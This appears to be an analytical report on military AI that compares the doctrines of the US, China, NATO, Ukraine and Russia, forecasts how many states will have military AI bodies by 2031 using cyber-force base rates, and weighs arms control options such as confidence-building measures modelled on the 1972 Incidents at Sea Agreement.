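NATO's AI texts contain the clearest case of borrowing. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's AI strategy followed in October 2021 with six principles of responsible use. Five closely match the American ones, with equity becoming "bias mitigation", and the sixth is lawfulness. Both documents call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that two drafting teams are unlikely to have chosen independently.

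Similar words may not lead to similar conduct. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) compare American, British and Indian principles with China's more general position paper at the UN. They expect the four governments to apply even the shared terms differently. NATO allies already do so, since Britain's 2022 policy has its own formula, "context-appropriate human involvement", for weapons that identify and attack targets. NATO may also again be holding a text that its author, the United States, has moved away from. In his strategy, Hegseth dismissed earlier thinking on responsible AI as "utopian idealism", and he ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memo.

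Within the alliance, practice has spread by a different route, through the purchase of software. In 2025 NATO's operational headquarters bought the American Maven Smart System. Staff who use American targeting software will probably pick up some American habits, whatever their principles.

In Ukraine, the practice came first. Drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses roughly 400 types. Delta, the software that coordinates Ukraine's drone operations, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers added features to meet soldiers' needs, including live video with AI analysis and tools to keep friendly drones out of each other's way. Links to NATO systems came later. Ukrainian units also earn points for hits they confirm on video and can spend the points on drones of their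 choice.

Russian military theorists named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools produced by volunteers. Russia has effectively shelved its own twenty-year-old command network, which resembled the American plan to connect every military service. A large top-down design gave way to tools that worked at the front, as happened more slowly with network-centric warfare in Europe.

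### Where the doctrines meet

The table leaves out much variation within each column, especially among NATO members.

| Element | United States | China | NATO | Ukraine and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New models within 30 days; AI agents in battle management | Deciding faster than the enemy | Faster adoption by all members | Short path from drone video to strike |
| Data | Offices must justify refusals to share | Civilian data and firms serve the military | Common standards | One live map of the battlefield |
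| Mass of cheap systems | Goal of the planned autonomous command | Swarms in military writing; precision in the main concept | Largely up to members | Already the main way of striking |
| Delegation to junior officers | Strong on paper, weaker in practice | Weak; party committees share command | Strong on paper | Strong in Ukraine, patchier in Russia |
| Political control | Civilian leaders and Congress | The Communist Party commands the military | Each government controls its own forces | Civilian president in both; far less oversight in Russia |
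| Human approval of force | "Appropriate" judgment; no fixed rule | General call for control | Human responsibility; no fixed rule | Usually a commander; some drones finish the attack alone |

The top three rows show convergence, but "speed" covers two things. Much of the American strategy is about how quickly the Pentagon buys and updates software, whereas Chinese writers mostly mean how quickly a commander decides in battle. A military could do well on one and badly on the other.

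The evidence of convergence is stronger for the use of cheap weapons in large numbers, because money and factories are following that approach. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used. Russia was already fighting that way in October 2025, when it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones but only 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities. These similarities probably come more from a shared lesson of the war than from one great power copying another's documents.

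Militaries could use the same software either to delegate decisions or to centralize them. China's military press has complained for years that many officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions on their own. A headquarters that distrusts its junior officers may use AI to direct them in more detail, while a Ukrainian company uses it to act without asking permission. China's system of party committees and political commissars also encourages tighter control from above.

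Written policies on human approval differ less than officials suggest. Neither the American directive nor NATO's principles require a person to approve each strike, and China has adopted no formal principles. In the field, a Ukrainian or Russian drone strike typically takes three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision. Russia has gone furthest towards removing people from this process with its V2U drone, but how far is uncertain, because Bondar and Mande first write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

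### A procedure for comparing doctrines

1. **Match the type of text.** Compare a strategy with a strategy and a manual with a manual, and record the version and the rank of whoever approved it. An essay by a Chinese colonel in a military newspaper is not the counterpart of an American directive.

2. **Turn each element into a question with a checkable answer.** "Does the doctrine value speed?" will get a yes everywhere. "What rank can approve a drone strike, and how long does approval take?" will not.

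3. **Go back to the original language.** The Chinese word *zizhu* (自主) can mean "autonomous", but it also means "independent" in the sense of home-grown technology. A common phrase for secure domestic supply, *zizhu kekong*, can come out of a translation program as "autonomous and controllable", and a sentence about computer chips then reads like a policy on weapons. Two translators should work separately on any passage that carries the argument.

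4. **Allow for the audience.** The June memorandum accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight, and offers no evidence. China's UN paper stresses safety and control, and was also meant for foreign readers. Readers bring their own slant too. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the June memorandum as its title suggests, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the same document as a more careful turn. Two people should code each text without seeing the other's answers.

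5. **Score practice separately from text.** Contracts, exercises, training courses and soldiers' accounts are better evidence than speeches. For China, the Foreign Policy Research Institute points to a Georgetown University study of 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The evidence will be lopsided, though. The United States has auditors who publish its failures and China does not, so an analyst who simply counts known departures from doctrine will conclude that Americans ignore their documents and the Chinese obey theirs.

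6. **Find out how old the idea is.** If a state's officers were writing about it before the supposed model appeared, copying explains at most the new label.

7. **Compare two dates, and allow for luck.** Suppose an analyst sorts each of the six elements above into one of three positions. Two militaries with nothing in common, and equally likely to take any position, would still match on two elements on average. They would match on four or more about 10 percent of the time:

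   (15 × 4 + 6 × 2 + 1) / 729 = 73 / 729 ≈ 0.10

Four matches out of six is therefore weak evidence of a link, and weaker still when the same technology is leading every military toward similar doctrine. A rise in matches after a rival publishes its doctrine is more informative, provided the analyst also checks a third state. If Chinese and Indian texts both moved closer to the American ones by the same amount after 2018, China and India were probably responding to something they had in common.

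## Working out a forecast

This forecast covers only organizations, because doctrine can spread without leaving anything to count. It estimates how many of the 172 states with active militaries will have a military body for AI or unmanned systems on 31 December 2031, and at what level. Ten states have such a body at the start of the forecast. Three of them (South Korea, Ukraine and Russia) have a national command, and none has a separate service. The other 162 states could still create a body.

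### From the base rate to a single state

The calculation starts from the yearly rate for cyber forces, about 3.4 percent. Over five years,

chance of adopting = 1 − (1 − 0.034)⁵ ≈ 16 percent

Few states are average, so the yearly rate needs multiplying by four factors.

In Blessing's model, the hazard rises with the number of active personnel to the power 0.892. A military five times larger than average has 5^0.892, or about 4.2, times the average hazard. This gives it a 14.3 percent chance each year and about a 54 percent chance over five years. The exponent has a standard error of 0.137, so the multiplier could plausibly range from 2.7 to 6.5, and the five-year chance from 39 to 71 percent.

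The average has to be a specific size, and 100,000 people is a reasonable choice because it is roughly the mean among militaries that have no AI body yet. Blessing's personnel figures evidently include paramilitary forces, since they put Brazil near 750,000 in 2006, far more than its army, navy and air force combined. An analyst should include paramilitary forces too.

The exponent on spending per soldier is 0.444 here, so doubling that spending multiplies the hazard by 1.36. Kirisci and Haskologlu found a much stronger effect, with each doubling multiplying the odds by about 2.8. But their model also gives richer countries lower odds, which offsets part of that effect, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

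The evidence on the effect of threat is mixed. Blessing's coefficient of 0.238 for each active conflict would raise the hazard by 27 percent, but the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Craig's data suggest a factor of about 3 for cyberattacks and close to 1 for cybersecurity strategies. A factor of 2 for a state at war, or one whose main rival has already adopted, is a judgement between these results, and the true value could be 1 or 3.

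The only usable number for the effect of allies is Kostyuk and Sidorova's hazard ratio of 1.25, which is for strategies, not military units. Kirisci and Haskologlu found no significant effect of membership in military organizations, so 1.25 is probably too high.

The forecast omits Blessing's other two strong predictors because his democracy effect is partly an effect of openness and his index of cyber resources overlaps with spending.

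Take a wealthy ally with 200,000 personnel that spends eight times the average per soldier and has more allies with AI bodies than most states do:

1. Size: 2^0.892 = 1.86
2. Spending: 8^0.444 = 2.52
3. Threat: 1
4. Allies: 1.25
5. Yearly chance: 3.4 percent × 1.86 × 2.52 × 1.25 = 19.9 percent
6. Five-year chance: 1 − 0.801⁵ = 67 percent

The same steps for three other kinds of state give very different answers.

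| State | Size | Spending | Threat | Allies | Yearly chance | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rival: 2 million personnel, twice the average spending | 14.5 | 1.36 | 2 | 1 | Over 100% | Formula fails |
| Wealthy ally | 1.86 | 2.52 | 1 | 1.25 | 19.9% | 67% |
| State at war: 500,000 personnel, average spending | 4.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 28.6% | 81% |
| Poor neutral: 20,000 personnel, a quarter of the average spending | 0.24 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.35% | 2% |

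The formula shouldn't be used on the very largest militaries, because it gives them a yearly chance above 100 percent, which is impossible. This matters little in practice, since the great powers all have AI organizations already.

All ten states with AI or drone bodies have more than 100,000 active personnel. The record so far therefore supports the strong size effect, even though such an effect may look suspicious for something as cheap as an office.

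### How fast the whole group moves

The 3.4 percent rate assumes that military AI is now roughly where cyber forces were in 2007, when ten states had one and a wave of adoption was about to start. The same number of states now have a military AI organization, but that is a coincidence, and adoption over the next five years may not follow the same path.

The record for military AI itself suggests a much lower rate. Five states (Ukraine, France, Israel, Poland and Russia) created their first military AI body in the three years to December 2026. About 167 states had none at the start of that period, so the rate was about 1 percent a year. This is the most direct evidence available, but it is biased downward because the English-language press rarely covers small states' offices.

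National cybersecurity strategies spread much faster than cyber forces. In Kostyuk and Sidorova's data, 80 of the 143 states without a strategy at the end of 2010 had one eight years later, an average of 9.7 percent of the remaining states each year. Writing a document is easier than opening an office, and opening an office is easier than building a cyber force, so 9.7 percent is best treated as a ceiling on how fast offices spread. The geometric mean of 9.7 percent and 3.4 percent is 5.7 percent.

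| Case | Yearly rate | Chance for an average state by 2031 | New adopters | Total in 2031 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI's own recent rate | 1.0% | 5% | 8 | 18 | 25% |
| Central: cyber forces, 2007–2018 | 3.4% | 16% | 26 | 36 | 50% |
| Fast: between a cyber force and a strategy | 5.7% | 25% | 41 | 51 | 25% |

The weights are a judgement. Together they give about 35 states with at least a coordinating office in 2031.

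The S-curve fitted to Blessing's counts, with a growth rate (r) of 0.20, gives only 25 adopters. The same curve gave the fast projection for cyber forces after 2018, but it is fairly slow here because a curve that starts from ten adopters takes years to steepen.

The range from 18 to 51 matters more than the figure of 35. It has to be wide because states don't decide independently, and one war or alliance target can move twenty ministries to act in the same year. If each state did decide independently, the total would fall between about 26 and 44 nearly all the time.

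Applying the three cases to the four states narrows the range of forecasts somewhat. The forecast for the wealthy ally falls from 67 to 62 percent and for the state at war from 81 to 74 percent, while the poor neutral's stays at about 2 percent.

### National commands

The nearest cyber equivalent of a national AI command is a unified cyber force. In 2018, 17 of the 61 states with cyber forces (28 percent) had one. The same share of 35 AI adopters would be about ten.

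That is probably too many for 2031, since the 28 percent took eleven years to build up after 2007. An annual rate allows for the time this takes. Fourteen cyber forces rose from a lower scale to a unified one over roughly 410 state-years, a rate of 3.4 percent a year. The rate of first adoption is also 3.4 percent, by coincidence. Another 3 of the 54 new cyber forces were unified from the start.

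| Where a command could come from | Expected number in 2031 |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Ukraine and Russia, with a 40 percent chance that Seoul abolishes its command | 2.6 |
| The planned American command | 0.8 |
| India, Britain, France, Israel and Poland, at 16 percent each | 0.8 |
| China | 0.35 |
| New adopters that start with a command: 25 × 3/54 | 1.4 |
| New adopters that start lower and then rise: 24 × 2.5 years × 3.4 percent | 2.0 |
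| Total | about 8 |

Applying the 28 percent share to the slow and fast cases gives a rough range of 5 to 14 commands. Most of these will begin as drone commands, so the number whose main task is AI or autonomy will be lower, at least at first.

The American entry is based on a Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026, which Vincent obtained. It calls for the department to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Planners were also to direct the services on new career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026 and to confer with Congress on the command's special authorities by the end of that year. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't legislate.

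The Pentagon decides for itself when a command has reached initial capability, so the October 2027 date is easier to meet than it sounds. The most recent new combatant command, Space Command, opened in August 2019, eight months after the president ordered it. The plan is vulnerable because much of the start-up funding depends on a bill that may not pass, and a new president takes office in January 2029. A 65 percent chance of meeting the October 2027 date and an 80 percent chance of a working command in 2031 seem about right.

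The estimate for China starts from two earlier gaps between the creation of US and Chinese military organizations. The Strategic Support Force appeared about five and a half years after US Cyber Command, and the Aerospace Force a little over four years after the US Space Force. The same gaps after October 2027 would put a Chinese command in 2032 or 2033, just after the forecast period ends. However, neither precedent is clearly a case of copying, and the war in Ukraine gives Beijing a reason to act that is unrelated to Washington. Allowing for both points, the estimate is a 35 percent chance that China will have publicly acknowledged such a command by the end of 2031.

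The cyber rates imply a chance of about 9 percent for the wealthy ally. The state at war is harder to forecast. Ukraine and Russia both built national drone commands while fighting each other, but Israel, at war for much of the same period, opened only an office. The figure of about 30 percent is a guess based on these three cases.

### A separate service

Only 2 of the 61 states with cyber forces in 2018 had made them a separate service, or 3.3 percent. Taken at face value, that share of 35 adopters comes to 1.2 AI services. Here too time matters. Blessing's counts add up to about 450 years in which some state had a cyber force, and two services in 450 state-years is 0.44 percent a year. AI adopters should accumulate about 112 state-years by the end of 2031, so

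expected services = 112 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.5

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39 percent

The expected number should come down, perhaps by half, because cyber forces had their own networks to defend and attack, and AI has no comparable domain. Halving it gives a forecast of about 22 percent. One of the two cyber services has since disappeared, so 20 percent is a reasonable round figure.

The American AI Force makes up only a small part of that, because it needs an act of Congress. *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the closest comparable proposal, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment to create a cyber service under the Army, fell just short in June. The proposal could pass next year, and a cyber service could one day take on AI. But it failed despite years of advocacy, and an AI Force has no published plan, so its chance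 of being created by 2031 is perhaps 5 percent.

A more likely route is for Ukraine or Russia to raise its drone arm to the rank of the army and navy after autonomy has become the arm's main work.

| | Any AI body | National command | Separate service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rival (China) | Has one | 35% | 3% |
| Wealthy ally | 62% | 9% | Under 1% |
| State at war | 74% | 30% | 2% |
| Poor neutral | 2% | Under 1% | Near zero |
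| World, end of 2031 | 35 states (18–51) | 8 states (5–14) | 20% chance of at least one |

### Why it could go faster

Commercial supply is the obvious reason. A ministry that wanted a cyber force in 2010 had to find people who could break into networks, and few were for hire, whereas one that opens an AI office in 2027 can buy or download a good model the same day.

The war in Ukraine is also a public demonstration of a kind cyber forces never had. Cyber operations are secret and their effects are easy to dispute, but anyone can watch a cheap drone destroy a tank. If adoption surges in the years after a war, as the learning explanation predicts, most of the surge hasn't happened yet.

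At least fifty militaries without an AI body already had a cyber force in 2018, and therefore have some technical staff, secure networks and officers who have already debated where a new specialty belongs. The central case requires about 26 new adopters, equal to roughly half of that pool, which is demanding but possible. Most new cyber forces started inside an existing signals or intelligence unit. Many AI cells will probably start the same way inside a cyber command, where a careless count will miss them.

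### Why it could go slower

The best argument for slower spread is that a separate AI organization may be the wrong way to organize military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz sorts the military uses of AI into steering machines, interpreting information and assisting command. An army needs these in artillery, logistics, intelligence and personnel, and putting them all under one commander would take them away from the people who use them.

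This argument is close to decisive against a separate service, and the forecast for a service already includes it. It is weak against offices, because a technology that every branch uses creates more need for common data and buying rules. Commands fall in between. A command for autonomous systems would have drones, crews, launch sites and spare parts to manage, while a command for analysis software would have almost nothing physical. So the commands that do appear should mostly be for drones, with software staying in offices and existing headquarters.

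Offices could also close. The American one lost rank in 2025, and a ministry may decide it no longer needs an AI office once AI is as ordinary as email. None of the cyber forces in Blessing's data closed, so the base rate doesn't account for closures. If 2 percent of offices closed each year, the 2031 total would be only about two lower, but the effect would grow quickly after that.

### Published forecasts

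No one appears to have published a forecast of the number of military AI organizations. Horowitz's 2018 article comes closest.

The article's prediction of fast spread through commercial AI has mostly come true for the technology, yet only ten states had a military AI body eight years later. The article also covered only narrow AI, or systems built for one task, because these seemed most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades. Well within that period, the American military was using general-purpose language models to sort targets. Organizations spread more slowly than the prediction implied even though the technology moved faster than the article assumed, which is a reason to keep a good deal of weight on the slow case.

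### Events that should change the numbers

The simplest warning sign is the number of new adopters. The expected number for 2027 is 1.6 in the slow case, 5.5 in the central case and 9.2 in the fast case. If adoptions arrive at random around those averages, a count of two is about four times as likely in the slow case as in the central one. Finding two would therefore change the weights on the slow, central and fast cases from 25, 50 and 25 percent to about 67, 32 and 1 percent, and the forecast for 2031 would drop from 35 states to about 23. Finding nine would raise it to about 46.

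An analyst should wait until the middle of 2028 to make this calculation, because new offices often take months to become visible and a count made on New Year's Day would nearly always favour the slow case.

Single events matter more for commands and services. The revised figures below are rough.

| Event | Revision |
|---|---|
| No American commander nominated by July 2027 | Chance of initial capability by 1 October 2027 falls from 65% to about 25% |
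| The US services open robotics career fields with their own schools | American command in 2031 rises from 80% to about 90%, since careers are harder to cancel than headquarters |
| Congress gives the American command its own buying and training powers | AI Force falls from 5% to about 2%, because much of the case for it would be gone |
| China shows a named unmanned or AI force at a parade or in an official text | China's command rises from 35% to 80% or more, depending on its rank |
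| South Korea abolishes its drone command | Expected commands fall by less than one, but later forecasts need a rate of closure |
| Ukraine or Russia raises its drone arm to equal rank with the army | Chance of at least one AI service rises from 20% to about 60%, with the rest turning on whether autonomy is its main task |

The table doesn't include presidential speeches because, judging by past cases, an announcement without a law, budget or commander to support it should change these numbers by a point or two at most.

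### Scoring it later

Most of the disputes in 2031 will be about what counts, so the rules need fixing now.

1. **Freeze the baseline.** Save the list of ten states with its sources. If coders later discover an office that opened before December 2026, they should add it to the baseline and not to the new adopters. Otherwise better searching will look like faster spread.

2. **Score operational bodies.** Announcements and new names don't count. Closed bodies stay in the record with an end date but leave the 2031 total.

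3. **Keep two totals.** One should include drone commands and the other only bodies whose main task is AI or autonomy. The forecast of eight commands refers to the first.

4. **Wait a year.** Two coders should settle the 2031 status of each state at the end of 2032, separately, and mark a state "unknown" where the evidence is missing. Unknown states drop out of the score, and the number of them belongs beside the result.

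5. **Use the Brier score for probabilities.** This is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't:

   score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better and zero is perfect. If no state has an AI service at the end of 2031, the 20 percent forecast scores 0.04. If one does, it scores 0.64. A single result is weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because events given a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five.

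The adjustments for size, spending, threat and allies can be tested properly because they produce a separate forecast for each of the 162 states. Forecasting 16 percent for every state would score about 0.13 on average if 16 percent of them adopted. If the adjusted forecasts don't score better than that, the next forecaster should drop the four factors and keep the base rate.

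## Matching arms control measures to the pattern of spread

The forecast for the end of 2031 is about eight national commands, up from three now, and about 35 states with at least an office. Negotiators therefore have a few years to limit national commands while they are still rare. Offices are already too cheap and easy to open to be limited.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) sorts arms control measures by the stage of a weapon's life they apply to. Nonproliferation rules keep states from getting the underlying technology. A ban allows the technology but forbids the weapon, while an arms limitation treaty caps the number of weapons. Rules on use restrict what armies do with the weapon in war without limiting their arsenals.

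A weapon's cost and how widely it has spread limit which arms control measures are practical. States can deny others a technology only while a few suppliers control it. They can cap numbers if the weapon is expensive enough to be scarce and big enough to see. Bans are easiest to agree on before armies depend on the weapon. Once dozens of states own a cheap weapon, the only options left are usually rules on conduct and confidence-building measures such as hotlines, which do not limit weapons.

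Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement is more feasible when it needs fewer parties. Suppose each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping to a limit for ten years, independently of the others. Then, with N parties,

chance that all comply = 0.95^N

If each party to a treaty independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 77 percent with five parties and 17 percent with 35. In practice, one state's cheating gives others a reason to cheat, and some treaties survive a few violators. The calculation is still a reason for caution about numerical limits that dozens of states must all respect.

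### Four precedents

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the classic limit on numbers. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he also wanted to fix American, British and Japanese tonnage at 10 to 10 to 6. France and Italy also joined the treaty. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) gives the limits as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan had reason to accept the smaller share because an arms race would have strained its economy, and its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too.

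The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that intelligence services could tell a battleship from a merchant ship by its guns, armour and engines, and could follow its construction in the shipyard. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the powers raced to build those instead and had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. Italy and Japan also built cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons allowed, which observers couldn't check because they could count ships but not weigh them.

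The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was an attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five states had tested a bomb by then, and few others could make enriched uranium or plutonium without foreign help. But a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. American officials concluded that they could often find a nuclear plant from outside but usually couldn't tell what went on in it. The treaty therefore bans most members from having the bomb but allows them to have the fuel, and relies on international inspectors to check where the fuel goes.

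Governments accepted inspectors at nuclear plants because the plants reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up well, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb.

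Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium because few companies can make them. A small AI office needs hardly any of them, though, so a nonproliferation policy for AI would affect the great powers' rivals but almost none of the other states in the forecast.

American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years when the two governments began negotiating about it in 1967. The talks led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, Center for a New American Security, 2021) explains that the agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres, set up ways to signal what ships and submarines were doing, and committed the two sides to regular consultation. It set no limit on ships, and each navy could see at once whether the other was complying.

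Horowitz's later *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* credits the agreement with only mildly lowering the risk of accidental conflict, which seems about right. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. The agreement covered how ships should pass each other, but it did not settle where they had the right to sail.

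The UN's work on cyber operations had the poorest results. In July 2015, a group of government experts, including one from Russia, agreed on voluntary norms that discourage attacks on critical infrastructure. Blessing counts 48 states that already had cyber forces by that year. Five months after the agreement, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

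Diplomats took up cyber arms control while few states had cyber forces. Russia took the subject to the UN in 1998 and the first expert group met in 2004, according to Tikk in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, and Blessing counts only eight cyber forces in 2005. The parties were few enough for a deal, but they disagreed about what they were trying to prevent, and the first group couldn't agree on a report. Governments still disagree. According to Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023) in *Cyberspace and Instability*, some want "stability" in cyberspace to avoid a war between great powers, while others want it to protect their own regimes. Starting early helps only if the parties share a goal and can verify that they are achieving it.

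### Why software is so hard to control

Vaynman and Volpe explain why compliance with arms control is hard to check. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they ask narrower questions, including how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which they call distinguishability. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people build it, where they put it and how fast they can convert it. If the two versions look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring.

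The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, called integration. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector learns that has nothing to do with the treaty. A visit to a drone factory to look for armed drones would also show how the country makes its other drones.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: states agreed limits | Warships, aircraft: limits, with restricted inspections or none |
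| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

The bottom right cell is the "dead zone," where states need close inspections to catch cheating but letting inspectors in is too risky.

The most convincing evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites to launch spacecraft and test missiles. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart in the 1960s, but later a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also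 wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Only two of the study's 24 technologies ever fell in the easiest cell and five in the dead zone, which is limited evidence for a general law. The table also understates the importance of politics. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 even though missiles were still easy to count.

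Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be a worst case for arms control because the signs of military use lie inside the code and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. Their reasoning fits the record so far. The language model that sorts targets in Maven comes from a company that also sells models to offices, and new instructions can switch a model between office work and target sorting in minutes.

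However, their data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. Their example is electricity, to which Horowitz compared AI. The verdict on AI therefore extends the theory to a case on which it was not tested.

Some military AI systems are also easier to control than others. A large uncrewed combat jet needs a runway and a specialized factory, which makes it closer to a conventional aircraft than to a hobby drone. States limited aircraft in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, but that precedent is only mildly encouraging. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the treaty was one of just two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that required verification, and the parties have since abandoned it.

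For everything else in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to manage behaviour instead of trying to limit capability. A state can see what an autonomous boat does without reading its code, but it can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### What an organization offers that software does not

By the same test, an AI command is much easier to control than AI itself. Civilian companies don't have four-star headquarters, and other states can learn that one has opened without sending inspectors. Four features of an AI command are useful to negotiators.

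Rivals can track a command's funding every year if its budget is public. The Pentagon's request for its autonomous warfare group is public, and so is Congress's failure to provide most of the money. But China publishes nothing comparable, so a treaty that relied on budgets would bind the more open side.

It also has a commander, who can sign agreements for the force and discipline people who break the rules. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and each could give orders to his own navy's ships. A coordinating office can't do either because it commands no units.

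A state can publish its doctrine to tell rivals what its uncrewed ships will do if someone fires at them. States already exchange doctrine as a confidence-building measure. An article in Lawfare, a national security law site, raises the concern that lying is easier when the technology itself gives little evidence of what its owner plans. Doctrine is therefore most useful where observers can compare it with behaviour, as they can at sea.

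Finally, a command gives rival states someone to contact. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) recommends that states agree on points of contact and procedures for reporting serious incidents, so that they can tell an accident from an attack. The counterpart may not answer, however. Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A reorganization can also remove the counterpart, as when China dissolved its Strategic Support Force in 2024.

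These features make organizations good partners for an agreement, but banning them could push their work into other offices. The Treaty of Versailles dissolved the German General Staff in 1919 and forbade Germany to rebuild it in any form. Within months the German army had given the same work to a new "Troop Office". A government that promised not to create an AI command could likewise give the work to a directorate with an innocuous name. Its rivals would then face the same capability without a counterpart to contact.

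An agreement between commands would also miss much of the AI in use, such as Israeli and American targeting software, and would mostly cover drones, boats and aircraft. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because the systems covered are the most likely to encounter a rival's forces in peacetime.

### The lobby that comes with a service

Arms controllers may have good reason to want fewer military AI organizations, because a new service has careers and contracts to protect and will tend to see any limit on its weapons as a threat to its existence.

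The Japanese navy both committed Japan to the Washington Naval Treaty and later drove its withdrawal. Katō Tomosaburō signed the treaty as navy minister. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, opposed its ratio for capital ships, and officers who shared his view came to dominate the navy in the early 1930s. At the end of 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Rivals may also copy the new organization, as Russia probably did with Ukraine's drone force. The evidence from cyber on whether rivals respond to each other is mixed, but the evidence on armed forces suggests that they do.

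The usual reply is that AI will spread through artillery, intelligence and logistics whether or not anyone founds a service, so a state that holds back loses a negotiating partner and gains little restraint. This argument is persuasive for offices, since a few dozen officials buying software do not alarm rivals. It is weaker for commands and weakest for services, because a body with its own schools and promotion boards is much harder to shrink.

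So timing matters more than whether the body exists. Pentagon planners were already working on career fields for the American command in late 2026. If Washington and Beijing want to agree on how such commands operate, they would do better to start before thousands of officers have built careers around one way of operating.

### Prohibit early, or build confidence first?

One argument for banning a weapon early is that armies rarely give up weapons they already rely on. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has worked remarkably well. Its rule is simple and leaves little to argue about. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal by a group of researchers for a similar ban on autonomous weapons that operate independently of people.

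Early rules can rest on wrong assumptions about the technology, however. Before the First World War, the law required a warship to stop a merchant vessel and provide for its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so exposed itself to attack, and the rule collapsed during the war. A broad ban on autonomous weapons would come late, because some drones in Ukraine already finish their attacks without a pilot. In Scharre and Lamberth's account, military value is the most important reason controls fail, and cheap guidance that gets far more drones to their targets has great military value.

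A narrower ban has better prospects. CNAS suggests that nuclear states could promise to keep people in charge of every launch decision and to put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. No nuclear state had deployed such craft when the paper appeared, which makes them easier to renounce. The proposal would exempt one-way weapons such as missiles, so it might not cover Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed drone that behaves more like a torpedo.

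The paper also notes that cheating on the launch pledge would do little harm to the other parties, since states would mostly sign only if they already worked that way. For the same reason, the pledge would change little at first. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has the most reason to want automatic retaliation and the least reason to sign.

Horowitz and Scharre would start with confidence-building measures. Their main proposal is an agreement on autonomous incidents, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would share information about where they deploy autonomous systems, agree on how those systems behave near foreign forces, and keep a military channel open for questions. One possible rule is that an autonomous ship never fires first. If every state adopted this rule and announced that its ships would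 fire back, no state would gain from shooting first.

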